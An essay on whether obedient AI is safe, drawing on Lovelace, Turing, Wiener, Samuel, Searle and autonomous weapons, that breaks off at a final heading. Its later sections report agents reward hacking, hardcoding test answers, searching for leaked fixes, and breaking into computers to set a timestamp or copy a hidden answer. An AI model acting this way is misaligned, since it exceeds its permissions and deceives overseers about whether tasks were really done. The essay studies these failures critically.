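# Is an AI system dangerous if it only executes instructions? Obedience, speed, reliability and automated lethal force

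## What does it mean to say that a program only follows instructions?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program, or several working together, that does tasks people use their intelligence for, such as playing chess or answering questions. An old and popular view holds that no such system can be dangerous in itself, because a computer only does what people have told it to do. On this view, whoever wrote the program or gave the order is at fault if something goes wrong. The view goes back to a remark Ada Lovelace published in 1843 about a calculating machine that its inventor never completed. In 1960, a mathematician and an IBM engineer argued over it in the journal *Science*.

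The view that a program only follows instructions matters most where a wrong order kills people. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It may work exactly as built and strike exactly what its commander told it to strike, and still kill people whom nobody should have attacked.

"The instruction argument" is a convenient name for the view. Set out in steps, it runs:

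1. A computer does only what its program makes it do.
2. People make the program, and people give the computer its tasks.
3. Whatever a program that people have made causes a computer to do is something that people have told it to do.
4. A machine that does only what people have told it to do is no danger in itself.
5. Therefore a computer, and so an AI system, is no danger in itself.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who denies it has to find a false premise. The first problem is the word "told", which appears in premises 3 and 4 and can mean two things. In one sense, people have told a machine to do whatever the code they gave it makes it do, so every working computer does what it is told. In the other sense, people have told a machine to do only what they meant it to do. Whether a machine does only what its makers or users intend is a question of fact about that machine, and the answer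 may be no.

A program can run exactly as written and still not do what its programmer wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, repeats a tutor's story about this in *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008). A student had written a program to read in the number and price of some apples and carrots and print what they cost. It printed only zeroes, because the lines that printed the totals came before the lines that calculated them. The student protested that the computer should have rearranged the lines into the logical order.

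The argument is persuasive only if "told" changes meaning between premises 3 and 4. If "told" means "caused by the code", premise 3 is true by definition, but premise 4 has no support, because running code doesn't guarantee harmless results. If "told" means "intended", premise 4 looks more plausible (though people also intend harm, and intend things by mistake), but premise 3 is false whenever the code does something nobody intended.

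Yudkowsky fully accepts premise 1. He was answering people who told him that an AI able to rewrite its own code would throw off its makers' constraints. He replied that there is no ghost inside the machine that reads the program and decides whether to comply: "The program is the AI." His example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue played better moves than its programmers could have written down for it, but every move resulted from a chain of causes that began in their code.

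Without a ghost, nothing in the program can notice that an order was careless, which makes premise 1 less reassuring. Yudkowsky argues that what seems obvious to the programmer will not happen unless the programmer knows how to make it happen. The student had the same problem with the carrots on a smaller scale.

A defender of the argument can fairly reply that Deep Blue did do what its makers intended, because they intended it to win. This shows that people can intend a result without intending any of the steps. That is harmless in chess, because the rules define winning and no legal move can injure anyone. An order such as "protect the convoy" specifies much less, so more depends on what the program happens to do. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) predicts moral trouble of this kind even in mundane uses. Besides the possibility of machines "going rogue", it describes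 machines "inadvertently harming us while they carry out instructions we have given them".

### Code, weights, prompts and agents

People tell machines what to do in several quite different ways, and premise 3 is easier to believe of some than of others.

The oldest way to instruct a computer is to write out the steps. Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* starts from a human clerk who does sums by following a book of rules and has no authority to depart from them. In a digital computer, part of the memory replaces the book. An "executive unit" carries out the single operations, and a "control" takes the steps from memory in the right order. One step might be the number 6809430217, which makes the machine add the number at position 6809 to the number at position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. For Turing, programming meant putting the right table of such steps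 into the machine. Engineers build the control so that obedience, in his words, "necessarily happens", and no part of it evaluates whether a step is a good idea.

The programmer does not settle everything in advance, because some steps are conditional. For example, if position 4505 contains 0, the machine goes to the step at 6707; otherwise it continues to the next step. The programmer writes the condition once, and the data later determine which step the machine takes, perhaps in a case the programmer never thought of.

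Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described an early example of training, a machine that played checkers. It rated each possible move on such things as pieces gained or lost and the mobility of the pieces, multiplied each rating by a weight (a number representing its importance), added up the results, and made the move with the highest total. A simple machine keeps the weights its programmer chose, but the learning machine stopped from time to time to review its past games, worked out which weights would best have separated the wins from the losses, and used those weights from then on.

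Today's AI systems take the same idea much further. A large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has billions of weights, which an automatic procedure gradually adjusts until the model's output fits many examples or earns a high score. People write the training procedure, choose the examples and decide what earns the score, but they don't write the weights, and nobody can tell from the weights what the system will do in a new situation. Premise 2 therefore needs some care, because people do make the program, but indirectly, as a breeder produces a dog.

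From here on, "program" means the set of steps a computer carries out, whether someone wrote them by hand or training produced them, and "instruction" means an order or task that a person gives to the finished system. Turing used "instruction" for a single step of the program, and the double use has helped to prolong the argument. With a language model, the instruction is usually a prompt written in ordinary text. The computer executes the calculation that the model's weights define, with the prompt as input, rather than executing the prompt itself as it would code. Whether the result carries out the instruction depends on how training went.

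Turing foresaw something close to this. He proposed to use rewards and punishments to teach a machine to obey orders in a simple language. If the teacher then said "Do your homework now", the machine would store the fact that the teacher had said so, combine it with a stored belief that everything the teacher says is true, and start on the homework. The hardware would execute the machine's code automatically, but the builder and teacher would have to get the machine to obey a person's orders, and they might fail.

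An agent is an AI system that receives a task, then chooses and carries out the steps itself. A chatbot asked for a list of flights returns text, whereas an agent asked to book the cheapest flight searches, compares prices and pays, although the request mentioned none of these steps. People can supervise such a system in two ways. A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches and can stop actions already under way. For example, an officer who confirms every target before a weapon fires is in the loop, and an officer who watches a defence battery fire by itself, ready to switch it off, is on the loop.

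### From Lovelace to Turing

Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that the mathematician Charles Babbage planned in the 1830s. She translated an article on it by the Italian engineer L. F. Menabrea and added long notes, which appeared in 1843 as *Notes by the Translator*. A widely quoted passage comes from the last of them, Note G, which the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full. To guard against "exaggerated ideas" of the machine's powers, she wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

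Lovelace was writing about what the engine could do, not whether it was safe. Turing pointed out in a footnote that she did not say it could do *only* what we know how to order, although people who repeat the objection add that word. Those who make the instruction argument thus add a restriction to her modest statement about capability, then draw a conclusion about danger that she never drew.

One of Turing's replies to what he called Lady Lovelace's objection was that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine. With enough memory and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any other machine that works step by step. If some such machine could learn or originate things, the Analytical Engine could have done so too. "Whatever we know how to order" may therefore cover a great deal. Anyone who finds the phrase reassuring still has to explain what people could never learn to order a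 machine to do.

Turing's most famous reply was simpler: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He admitted that this was largely his own doing, since he calculated in a hurry and forgot his assumptions. But he thought the objection assumed that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences, a fallacy to which mathematicians and philosophers are prone. Someone can know every line of a program and still not know what it will do. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the next one.

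*Taking Turing by Surprise* (2018) calls Turing's reply that machines often surprise him "a bit quick", partly because "surprise" is ambiguous. The criticism has force if the question is whether machines are creative, because a man who misjudges a voltage and gets a shock has learned nothing about whether the wiring is original. But the shock can still hurt him, so a surprise caused by his own mistake is enough when the question is whether machines are dangerous.

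Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, even if the teacher can predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims at a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Given this difference, Turing found it strange to keep saying that a machine can only do what we know how to order. He also explained how a machine's rules can change when they are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. The basic rules stay fixed, and learning changes only less fundamental ones, somewhat as laws change under a constitution. A learning machine therefore still does what it is told in the first sense of "told", even if its teacher doesn't know what it has learned.

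Good (1962) recalled that people at early symposia on computing often said a computer will do only what its programmers program it to do, "except when it goes wrong". He thought the cliché had been useful for explaining the machines of that time to outsiders, but was less useful now that computers played checkers and proved elementary theorems. The idea persists in an essay by Halpern in The American Scholar, which uses Lovelace's words as the heading of its first part and argues that a computer cannot think, but "preserves our thoughts in executable form". That description fits Turing's table of steps very well, but fits the checkers program less well, because nobody had thought of its final weights beforehand.

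### Wiener against Samuel

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had at first seen the danger much as the instruction argument does. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes from a 1949 newspaper article of his that never ran, in which he predicted that machines would do what we ask them and not what we ought to ask. A few years later he wrote that the machine's dangers were not those of an independent will, but only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

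By the end of the decade Wiener had changed his emphasis. He lectured in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* printed a version on 6 May 1960. In it he attacked the common saying that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. He observed that people took this to mean that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who can step in and change its course whenever they like. He argued that machines already went beyond some of their designers' limits, and that this could make them dangerous as well as effective.

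Wiener's evidence was a checkers-playing program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it. It could weigh only a fixed list of factors, but its tactics and the weights it gave those factors were often unforeseen. Wiener concluded that such machines escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers. He allowed that people can perhaps, in principle, work out sooner or later why any machine did what it did. But they may do so long after the machine has finished, and this slowness can make their control worthless.

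He added that people want a machine to be both an intelligent slave and a subservient one, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He retold stories about magic that grants wishes to the letter, among them the genie of the *Arabian Nights* and the monkey's paw that brings a father £200 as compensation for his son's death. If we start a machine that we cannot interfere with in time, he wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He also worried about a machine that would learn its strategy for war from war games.

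Arthur Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. The IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* lists Samuel, who worked at IBM from 1949 to 1966, as a pioneer in machine learning. He had written IBM's checkers program, which was Wiener's main example. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the central passage of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer laid down, and that it can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. He added that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is unreal.

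Samuel and Wiener were partly arguing about different things. Samuel denied that machines have a will. Wiener had given him some cause by writing of machines coming to dominate their masters, but his argument about the checkers player does not require a will, only a program whose results its maker cannot foresee and may not be able to stop. The real disagreement is over Samuel's "subsidiary intentions". The weights that the checkers program arrived at did follow from Samuel's rules, and he intended the program to find good weights. But he could not have said beforehand what they would be, and he would have disowned bad ones. If the weights still count as his intentions, then "intention" covers anything that a person's code brings about. Samuel was right that the machine ran its code, but he gave no separate reason to think that it would do only what its programmer wanted.

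Samuel kept his view. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". P. R. Masani of the University of Pittsburgh later sent him an early paper of Wiener's to comment on, and drafts of his comments survive in a computer file of 4 March 1981. In them Samuel (1981) approved of the younger Wiener, quoted his sentence about our own stupidities and shortcomings, and called the conclusion "still valid". He accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and wrote that those who followed Wiener's view did science and civilization a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings".

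The historical record partly supports Samuel. He thought that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified and that the computer had done a great deal of good. Pessimists Archive, writing decades later, also counts Wiener's prophecies as failed. But Samuel himself remarked that computers had so far been used mainly to store and process information, and that the automatic factory had been slow to arrive. A good record in that work is weak evidence that machines are safe when they act in the world without a person at each step.

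In the same drafts, Samuel says the computer is a million times faster than the brain and has "a much greater reliability". Reliability can mean accuracy, or how rarely a system makes mistakes in its task. It can also mean fidelity, or how dependably it carries out its orders, right or wrong. Samuel was comparing electronic parts with a brain that loses cells, and parts that do not fail improve fidelity more than accuracy. Turing had made a related distinction between "errors of functioning", where a fault makes the machine depart from its design, and "errors of conclusion", where its output is false. He noted that a machine with no faults might still do nothing but type "0 = 1" repeatedly.

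Samuel even expected that these advances would have alarmed Wiener further. He answered that the failings belong to people, which settles who deserves the blame. His comments leave open how much damage those failings do when a machine carries them out that quickly and exactly.

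## Does it matter that human thinking may also be a program?

Samuel argued that Wiener's side had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. The second option, in Today in Science History's reprint, includes the belief that "man's actions are as mechanical as the machine's". Samuel evidently expected readers to find both options absurd, but many people who study the mind would readily choose the second. They think the brain is a physical organ that works by the same laws as everything else, so human actions have mechanical causes too.

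Samuel's opponents reject his assumption that nothing mechanical could have a real will, so they need not agree that the will is an illusion. Someone who thinks over an offer and turns it down has made a choice, even if the thinking consisted entirely of brain cells sending each other signals. On this view, people are mechanisms that have wills.

His second option can then serve as a reply to the instruction argument:

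1. Human thinking is nothing but the running of a program.
2. Human thinking can make people dangerous, for example when someone plans a murder.
3. Therefore, the running of a program can make a thing dangerous.

The argument is valid. If its premises are true, a murderer is dangerous despite only running a program, and that one example is enough to show that only running a program does not guarantee that a thing is harmless.

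If human thinking is a program, then something that only runs a program can be dangerous, but that doesn't mean every AI system is. A pocket calculator also runs a program, and it is harmless. To judge a particular AI system, people have to know what its program does and what equipment it controls.

A defender of the instruction argument can answer that if a program runs in the human head, nobody wrote it, because evolution and upbringing produced it. The defender can then say that people are dangerous for this reason, whereas a machine does only what people have told it to do. But suppose an engineer copied a murderer's program, step by step, into a robot. The robot would be as dangerous as the murderer, because what a program does depends on its steps and not on who wrote them. One premise of the instruction argument must then be false. If copying the program counts as telling the robot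 to murder, then a machine that does only what people have told it to do can be dangerous. If it doesn't, then a program that people have made can cause a machine to do things nobody told it to do.

### The mind as a computing system

All this depends on the first premise, a strong form of the computational theory of mind. Colombo's *Computational Theory of Mind* (2026) defines the theory as the claim that the mind is a computing system.

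The classical version is modeled on the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Turing described in 1936 after considering what people do when they calculate on paper. A scanner moves along a tape divided into cells and is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step, a table specifies, for the current state and the symbol in the current cell, whether the scanner writes a symbol, erases one, or moves left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing argued that such machines could carry out any step-by-step procedure with symbols that a person could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, almost everyone since has agreed.

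Turing's result is about calculation. The computational theory goes further and holds that people also reason, decide and solve problems in this way. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts first suggested something like it in 1943, and Hilary Putnam brought it into philosophy in 1967. Putnam argued that a state is a belief or a pain because of its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Either brain cells or silicon could fill that role. Jerry Fodor added that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that the mind manipulates these parts by rules. This would explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

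Supporters mean the theory literally. They prefer "computing system" to "computer", because "computer" suggests a machine that someone can reprogram, and most Turing machines have one fixed table of instructions. The theory therefore doesn't imply that anyone could load new orders into a person. It also doesn't require the mind to be a list of written rules, since a rival version compares the mind to a neural network, a web of simple units joined by weighted connections that change with learning. Because "program" here includes the results of training, the first premise could be true on either version.

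Nobody has shown that human thinking is a program. Colombo counts the success of artificial systems at learning, reasoning and language as support, but this evidence is indirect, because a machine may do a task differently from a brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory that the mind is a computational system was orthodox for many years but has since been challenged. No well-confirmed account explains how brain cells carry out computation of Turing's kind, though according to the same encyclopedia it would be rash to insist that they don't. Some critics object that thinking is a continuous exchange between brain, body and surroundings, which a theory of inner symbols neglects. Computationalists answer that a program can take input from the senses and control muscles.

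However, the reply to the instruction argument needs only a weaker premise. People can do great harm largely because they can plan. If planning is computation, then computation supplies much of what makes people dangerous, even if pain and love are something else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that all thought could be computation without any artificial computation being thought. Someone who accepts the theory may therefore still doubt that any existing machine thinks.

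### The Chinese room

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, denied that running a program could ever amount to thinking. In the late 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale had programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate it, such a program could answer no, although the story doesn't mention it. Some researchers claimed that the programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested the claim by imagining that he did the computer's work himself:

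1. Searle sits in a locked room. He reads English, but Chinese characters are only shapes to him.
2. People outside pass in three bundles of Chinese text. Unknown to him, these are background information, a story, and questions about the story.
3. A rule book in English tells him which shapes to pass back when he sees which others.
4. He becomes so good at this that the people outside can't tell his answers from those of a native speaker.
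5. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, although he does everything that a computer running the program would do.
6. Running the program is therefore not enough for understanding.

The best-known objection is the systems reply. Its defenders grant that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they argue that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system does understand it. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders reply that he would contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objected that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the other knows only which squiggle comes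 after which. He added that if the right input and output with a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach might count as understanding something too.

Searle complained that the systems reply assumes what it ought to prove. But he also assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing his work produces can understand it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher David Cole that challenges this assumption. Cole imagined that each of his own brain cells was conscious. Since no single cell understood English, the cells would find it implausible that together they did, even though Cole understands English.

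Searle agreed that we are "the instantiations of any number of computer programs" and that we can think, but he denied that running these programs is what makes us think. He attributed thinking to the biology of the brain, and allowed that some other material might have the same powers. If he is right, the first premise is false, because human thinking is more than running a program.

Even so, the Chinese room gives little support to the instruction argument, because the same answers come out of the room whether or not anyone inside understands them. If the questions were reports from a radar station and the answers were firing orders to a missile battery, Searle could kill hundreds of people without knowing that there was a war.

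He also remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn the neighbourhood down. The simulation burns nothing because it produces no heat. Simulated malice can still do harm, because a simulated decision to shoot will fire a gun if someone has connected the computer to one.

### Gödel's theorem and Dreyfus's doubts

Two other well-known objections hold that people can do things no program can. The philosopher J. R. Lucas proposed a mathematical one in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Their argument relies on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. Let S be a set of axioms and rules that a machine can use to prove statements of arithmetic. S is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. For any consistent S that covers enough arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "S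 does not prove G". S can't prove G, so G is true. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that G is true, which a machine limited to S can never prove. He concluded that the mathematician is not that machine, and that the same reasoning applies to any other machine someone proposes.

The standard answer to Lucas, which goes back to Putnam, is that the mathematician can show only that if S is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, one must also know that S is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent S can't prove its own consistency. The mathematician is better off than the machine only if he knows that S is consistent. That is hard to know if S contains all the rules by which his own mind works, because S must then be immensely complicated, he has never seen it, and people do contradict themselves.

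The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wide consensus that the objection fails, though it allows that some human abilities might exceed a Turing machine's for other reasons. In any case, the ability to see that unprovable statements are true has very little to do with why people are dangerous.

Hubert Dreyfus, later a colleague of Searle's at Berkeley, questioned whether programs could reproduce much more ordinary skills. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) argued that programs leave out three things people do all the time. People stay dimly aware of what lies at the edge of their attention, tell the essential from the accidental, and cope with ambiguity without listing every possible meaning. He concluded that whole areas of intelligent activity would require computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was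 the only existing prototype.

Dreyfus had good evidence for his doubts at the time. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 a program by Simon and two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves, and in 1965 Dreyfus could find no program that played even amateur chess. Simon's date was wrong by thirty years, but a digital computer, Deep Blue, did beat Kasparov. Later programs have beaten a top Go player and written fluent prose. Dreyfus was partly right about the method, since these later programs are neural networks that learned their skill through training rather than following handwritten rules. But they still run on digital computers, so his doubts apply much more to handwritten rules than to programs in general.

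A machine that lacked these abilities would not be safer. A weapon that can't tell the essential features of a soldier from the incidental ones may shoot a farmer carrying a rake.

### Does danger need a motive?

In a 2014 review for *The New York Review of Books*, Searle rejected the warning in philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that machines far more intelligent than people could threaten us. He reasoned that a malicious machine would need a real motive, that real motives require consciousness, and that computers aren't conscious. Literally speaking, he wrote, they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so machines that rise up and kill us by themselves are not a real danger. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, quotes the review at length. In *John Searle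 explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine sympathetically restates Searle's view that computers endanger us only when people misuse them, as people can misuse fire or nuclear reactions.

Searle also conceded that it is easy to imagine robots programmed by a conscious mind to kill every human they recognise. On his view, these robots would kill people without having any beliefs, desires or motives. His argument therefore rules out malice in machines, but they could still be very dangerous.

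Bostrom's argument never relied on malice. In a footnote he wrote that whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality" (thoughts that are really about something) "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book". As MIRI points out, Searle doesn't mention this. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, made a similar point in reply to another sceptic. His concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", meaning decisions that effectively achieve whatever goal the designer specified.

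Searle claimed that Deep Blue didn't really play chess against Kasparov because it wasn't conscious of playing. MIRI replied with the example of a person trapped on a giant chessboard, where Deep Blue moves a robotic knight that can crush him. He would want to know which outcomes the machine tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, not whether it counts as a chess player.

Much simpler things can also be dangerous without wanting anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody objects to the term "heat-seeking missiles". The missile may not literally seek anything, but it still turns towards the hot engine, and its lack of desires doesn't make the pilot any safer. A computer virus can copy itself from machine to machine and destroy files without wanting to. Jim Davies (2016), in *Program good ethics into artificial intelligence*, uses biological viruses as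 his example because they have neither consciousness nor intelligence.

These examples show that a thing can be dangerous without a motive. Bostrom expects superintelligent machines to treat people as obstacles or resources, but the examples don't show that he is right, which needs a separate argument. Consciousness still matters, because if a machine could suffer, people would have to consider its welfare, as MIRI says. But the machine's effect on everyone else might be the same whether or not it could suffer.

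In an essay for the Internet Governance Project, the sceptic Mueller argues, without relying on consciousness, that only living things have values and purposes, so people must tell a machine what to value and how much. To act against its program, a machine would have to get its own energy and materials, preserve itself and reproduce, and he thinks engineers are no closer to building one than they were in 1950. A machine's need for electricity and spare parts does give people some control over it that they don't have over rats. But a computer virus also depends on people for electricity, and it spreads anyway because they need their computers and keep them switched on.

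Mueller says that autonomous weapons "amplify the ability of humans to engage in indiscriminate killing", and that such a weapon can get out of control as a high-speed train can. His main concern is responsibility, which he thinks stays with the people who programmed the weapon and sent it out. That is a good reason to distrust a commander who blames the software. But a runaway train endangers the people in its path whoever is at fault, and having no purposes of its own does not make it safe. Mueller's actual claim is that machines are not becoming our rivals, and someone can agree with him and still think obedient machines are very dangerous.

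### Drives, bodies, conscience and fear

Even if minds are programs, people differ from machines in ways that affect how dangerous each is. Evolution gave people drives that make them more dangerous, such as rivalry, the desire for revenge and the wish to dominate. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom MIRI quotes, accuses people who fear an AI takeover of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In his view, despots wanted power because natural selection shaped their brains, not because they were clever. MIRI accepts that goals are separate from intelligence, but replies that machines with very different goals may still pursue the same means. In Bostrom's example, a machine that only calculates the digits of pi would still have a use for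 more resources and a reason to remove threats to its work. A machine without evolved drives can therefore still come into conflict with people.

Having a body gives people reasons to fight, but it also limits the harm they do. People have fought over food, water and land, whereas hunger will not drive a machine to loot a village. But a soldier also gets tired, has to sleep and eat, can be in only one place, and may run away to avoid being shot. A weapon with no such needs can continue until it runs out of power or ammunition.

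Most people also have a conscience, which they form as children among others who praise them, blame them and show when they are hurt. It generally makes people less dangerous, although a child who grows up in a violent community may learn to approve of violence. Davies mentions one process behind it, "affective empathy", which means feeling what someone else seems to feel. He suggests that a conscious AI might be less dangerous than an unconscious one because it might care about us more. This is speculation, but it is awkward for anyone who takes comfort in Searle's view, because a computer with no inner life can't pity us any more than it can hate us.

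Fear of punishment mostly makes people less dangerous as well. A man who would rob a bank may stay at home because he doesn't want to go to prison. The threat of punishment can't deter a missile, only the people who build, sell or launch it, and it may not deter them if they expect that no one will trace the missile to them. But the effect depends on who does the punishing. A soldier may shoot civilians because he is afraid of what his officers will do if he refuses.

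An automated weapon without anger, pity or fear would not shoot prisoners in revenge for a dead friend, as an angry soldier might. But if its commander orders it to shoot them, it has no feelings that might hold it back.

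## How can harm arise when no instruction asked for it?

An obedient machine can do harm in four ways, which differ in where the fault lies. In the first, the order itself is malicious, as when a thief tells an AI agent to empty a pensioner's bank account. In the other three, nobody asks for the harm.

The order may misstate what the person wants. Suppose a hospital manager wants patients to suffer less and orders a scheduling program to minimize the average wait. Three patients arrive together, two with sprained wrists that take ten minutes each to treat and one with a heart attack that takes two hours. If the doctor sees the heart patient first, the three wait 0, 120 and 130 minutes, an average of 83. The program puts him last because the three then wait 0, 10 and 20 minutes, an average of 10.

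An order may also be sound when given but cause harm because circumstances change. A drone sent to bomb a bridge will still bomb it if a ceasefire begins during the flight and nobody calls the drone back. The checkers machines of the 1950s had a harmless version of this fault. Wiener explained that most of them kept to one strategy for the whole game, which worked well while the board was full but made them clumsy near the end, when few pieces remained and getting into position mattered more than attacking.

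Lastly, an instruction may set a goal without specifying the steps, and the machine may choose harmful ones. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes an agent that had to write a post on a practice social media site during its training. The post had to show a particular last-modified time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent explored the computer it was working on, found a way to take full control of it, and changed the time. This harmed nobody because the site was only for practice, but taking control of a hospital's computer in the same way would have been a break-in.

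A machine that only executes instructions can do harm even when the person giving the order means well and nothing has changed since. This can happen when the order misstates what the person wants, or when it leaves the machine to choose some of the steps. These cases are harder to reconcile with the claim that such a machine isn't dangerous than cases involving wicked orders or changed circumstances, which raise the questions of whether a machine should refuse and whether anyone can stop it in time.

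### Wishes granted to the letter

Wiener used W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, which grants three wishes, to explain misstated orders. A father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He then wishes for his son back, and a ghost knocks at the door. He uses his last wish to send the ghost away. He gets what he asked for each time, but he never said that he wanted his son to stay alive, because nobody wishing for £200 would think to say it.

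Wiener also cited the genie a fisherman frees in the *Arabian Nights*. That story fits less well, because the genie has vowed to kill the fisherman and would be dangerous however carefully the man chose his words. The father's wish would end just as badly if the paw had no ill will.

Wiener expected the same trouble outside fairy tales, wherever two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" work together and one has not fully conveyed the purpose to the other. People can give each other short orders because they share so much background. Someone who shouts "Fetch a doctor, quickly!" doesn't need to tell the messenger not to run anyone over on the way, but a machine has only as much of that background as its makers have managed to put into it.

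Wiener's gravest example was a machine that decides when to launch missiles, a use of learning machines he thought quite likely. Such a machine couldn't learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity might be dead before there had been enough of them, and the weapons would have changed between wars. It would have to learn from war games, as officers do, and a game needs rules about who wins. If those rules don't match what people want for their country, he warned, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but that the nation does not survive.

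Suppose the game awards 10 points for every enemy city destroyed and deducts 5 for every city lost. A truce scores 0. A war in which each side loses 30 cities scores 300 − 150 = 150, so the machine chooses war. The designers could raise the penalty to 50 points, which would lower the war's score to −1,200. But they would also have to assign points to neutral countries, next year's harvest and everything else they care about, because anything without a point value doesn't affect the machine's choice.

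*The HAL dilemma* (2025), an essay from Brookings, a think tank in Washington, argues that the real danger is "AI doing exactly what we ask, at scale and without mercy". Its example of obedience is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts for the sake of its mission. It contrasts HAL with Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films that rebels and attacks humanity to preserve itself. An AI system told to raise profits might get rid of the regulators, and one told to end poverty might get rid of the poor.

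HAL is an odd model of obedience, since in its most famous line it refuses an astronaut's order. It defies him while serving the mission, so whether it is obedient depends on whose orders count. The essay also gives little evidence for its argument. It spends only a sentence or so each on a stock market crash, YouTube's recommendations and some military simulations, and the machine that abolishes the poor is imaginary. The essay makes a good case that perfect obedience can be dangerous, but not that it is more dangerous than rebellion.

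### Training for a score

Engineers now train AI systems in much the way Wiener imagined for his war machine. In reinforcement learning, an automatic check rewards a model's attempts at a task, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. For programming tasks the check is often a set of tests, which a program can pass without doing what the engineers want. For example, a model asked to write a list-sorting program could pass three tests by storing the three correct answers in the program, which would then fail on any other list.

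Researchers call this reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how tests of language models go wrong, defines it as improving a measured result by exploiting gaps in the measurement, without improving the outcome people wanted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example from about ten years earlier, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over and never finished the race.

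*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often language models cheat in this way when they work as agents with tools. The rate was 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and 0.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 didn't cheat, and they still succeeded at 86.2% and 88.5% of the tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially on hard tasks.

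A rate of zero in one test doesn't mean that a model never cheats. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling rates from different tests, because they depend heavily on the tasks and the opportunities to cheat. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models programming problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model looked for it anyway. They searched the software project's history for the official fix, then tried less obvious places, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to a shortcut the models had learned in training environments where the answer did leak.

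Cheating also becomes more common when the scoring openly conflicts with what the user wants. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents on two kinds of problems. In the first, the tests rejected solutions that the written problem allowed, so an honest program could fail. All three agents cheated at least occasionally on both kinds, but far more often on the first. The study also found less cheating in Anthropic's newer reasoning models than in its older ones, which suggests that developers can reduce it.

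OpenAI's technical report shows how training can teach a model to break in. An agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not read. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it into its own answer, and received the reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. The engineers wanted programming skill, but their scoring also rewarded stealing the answer. OpenAI later reviewed the model's training runs and found that this general kind of cheating had increased as training went on.

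### Would an intelligent machine know what people meant?

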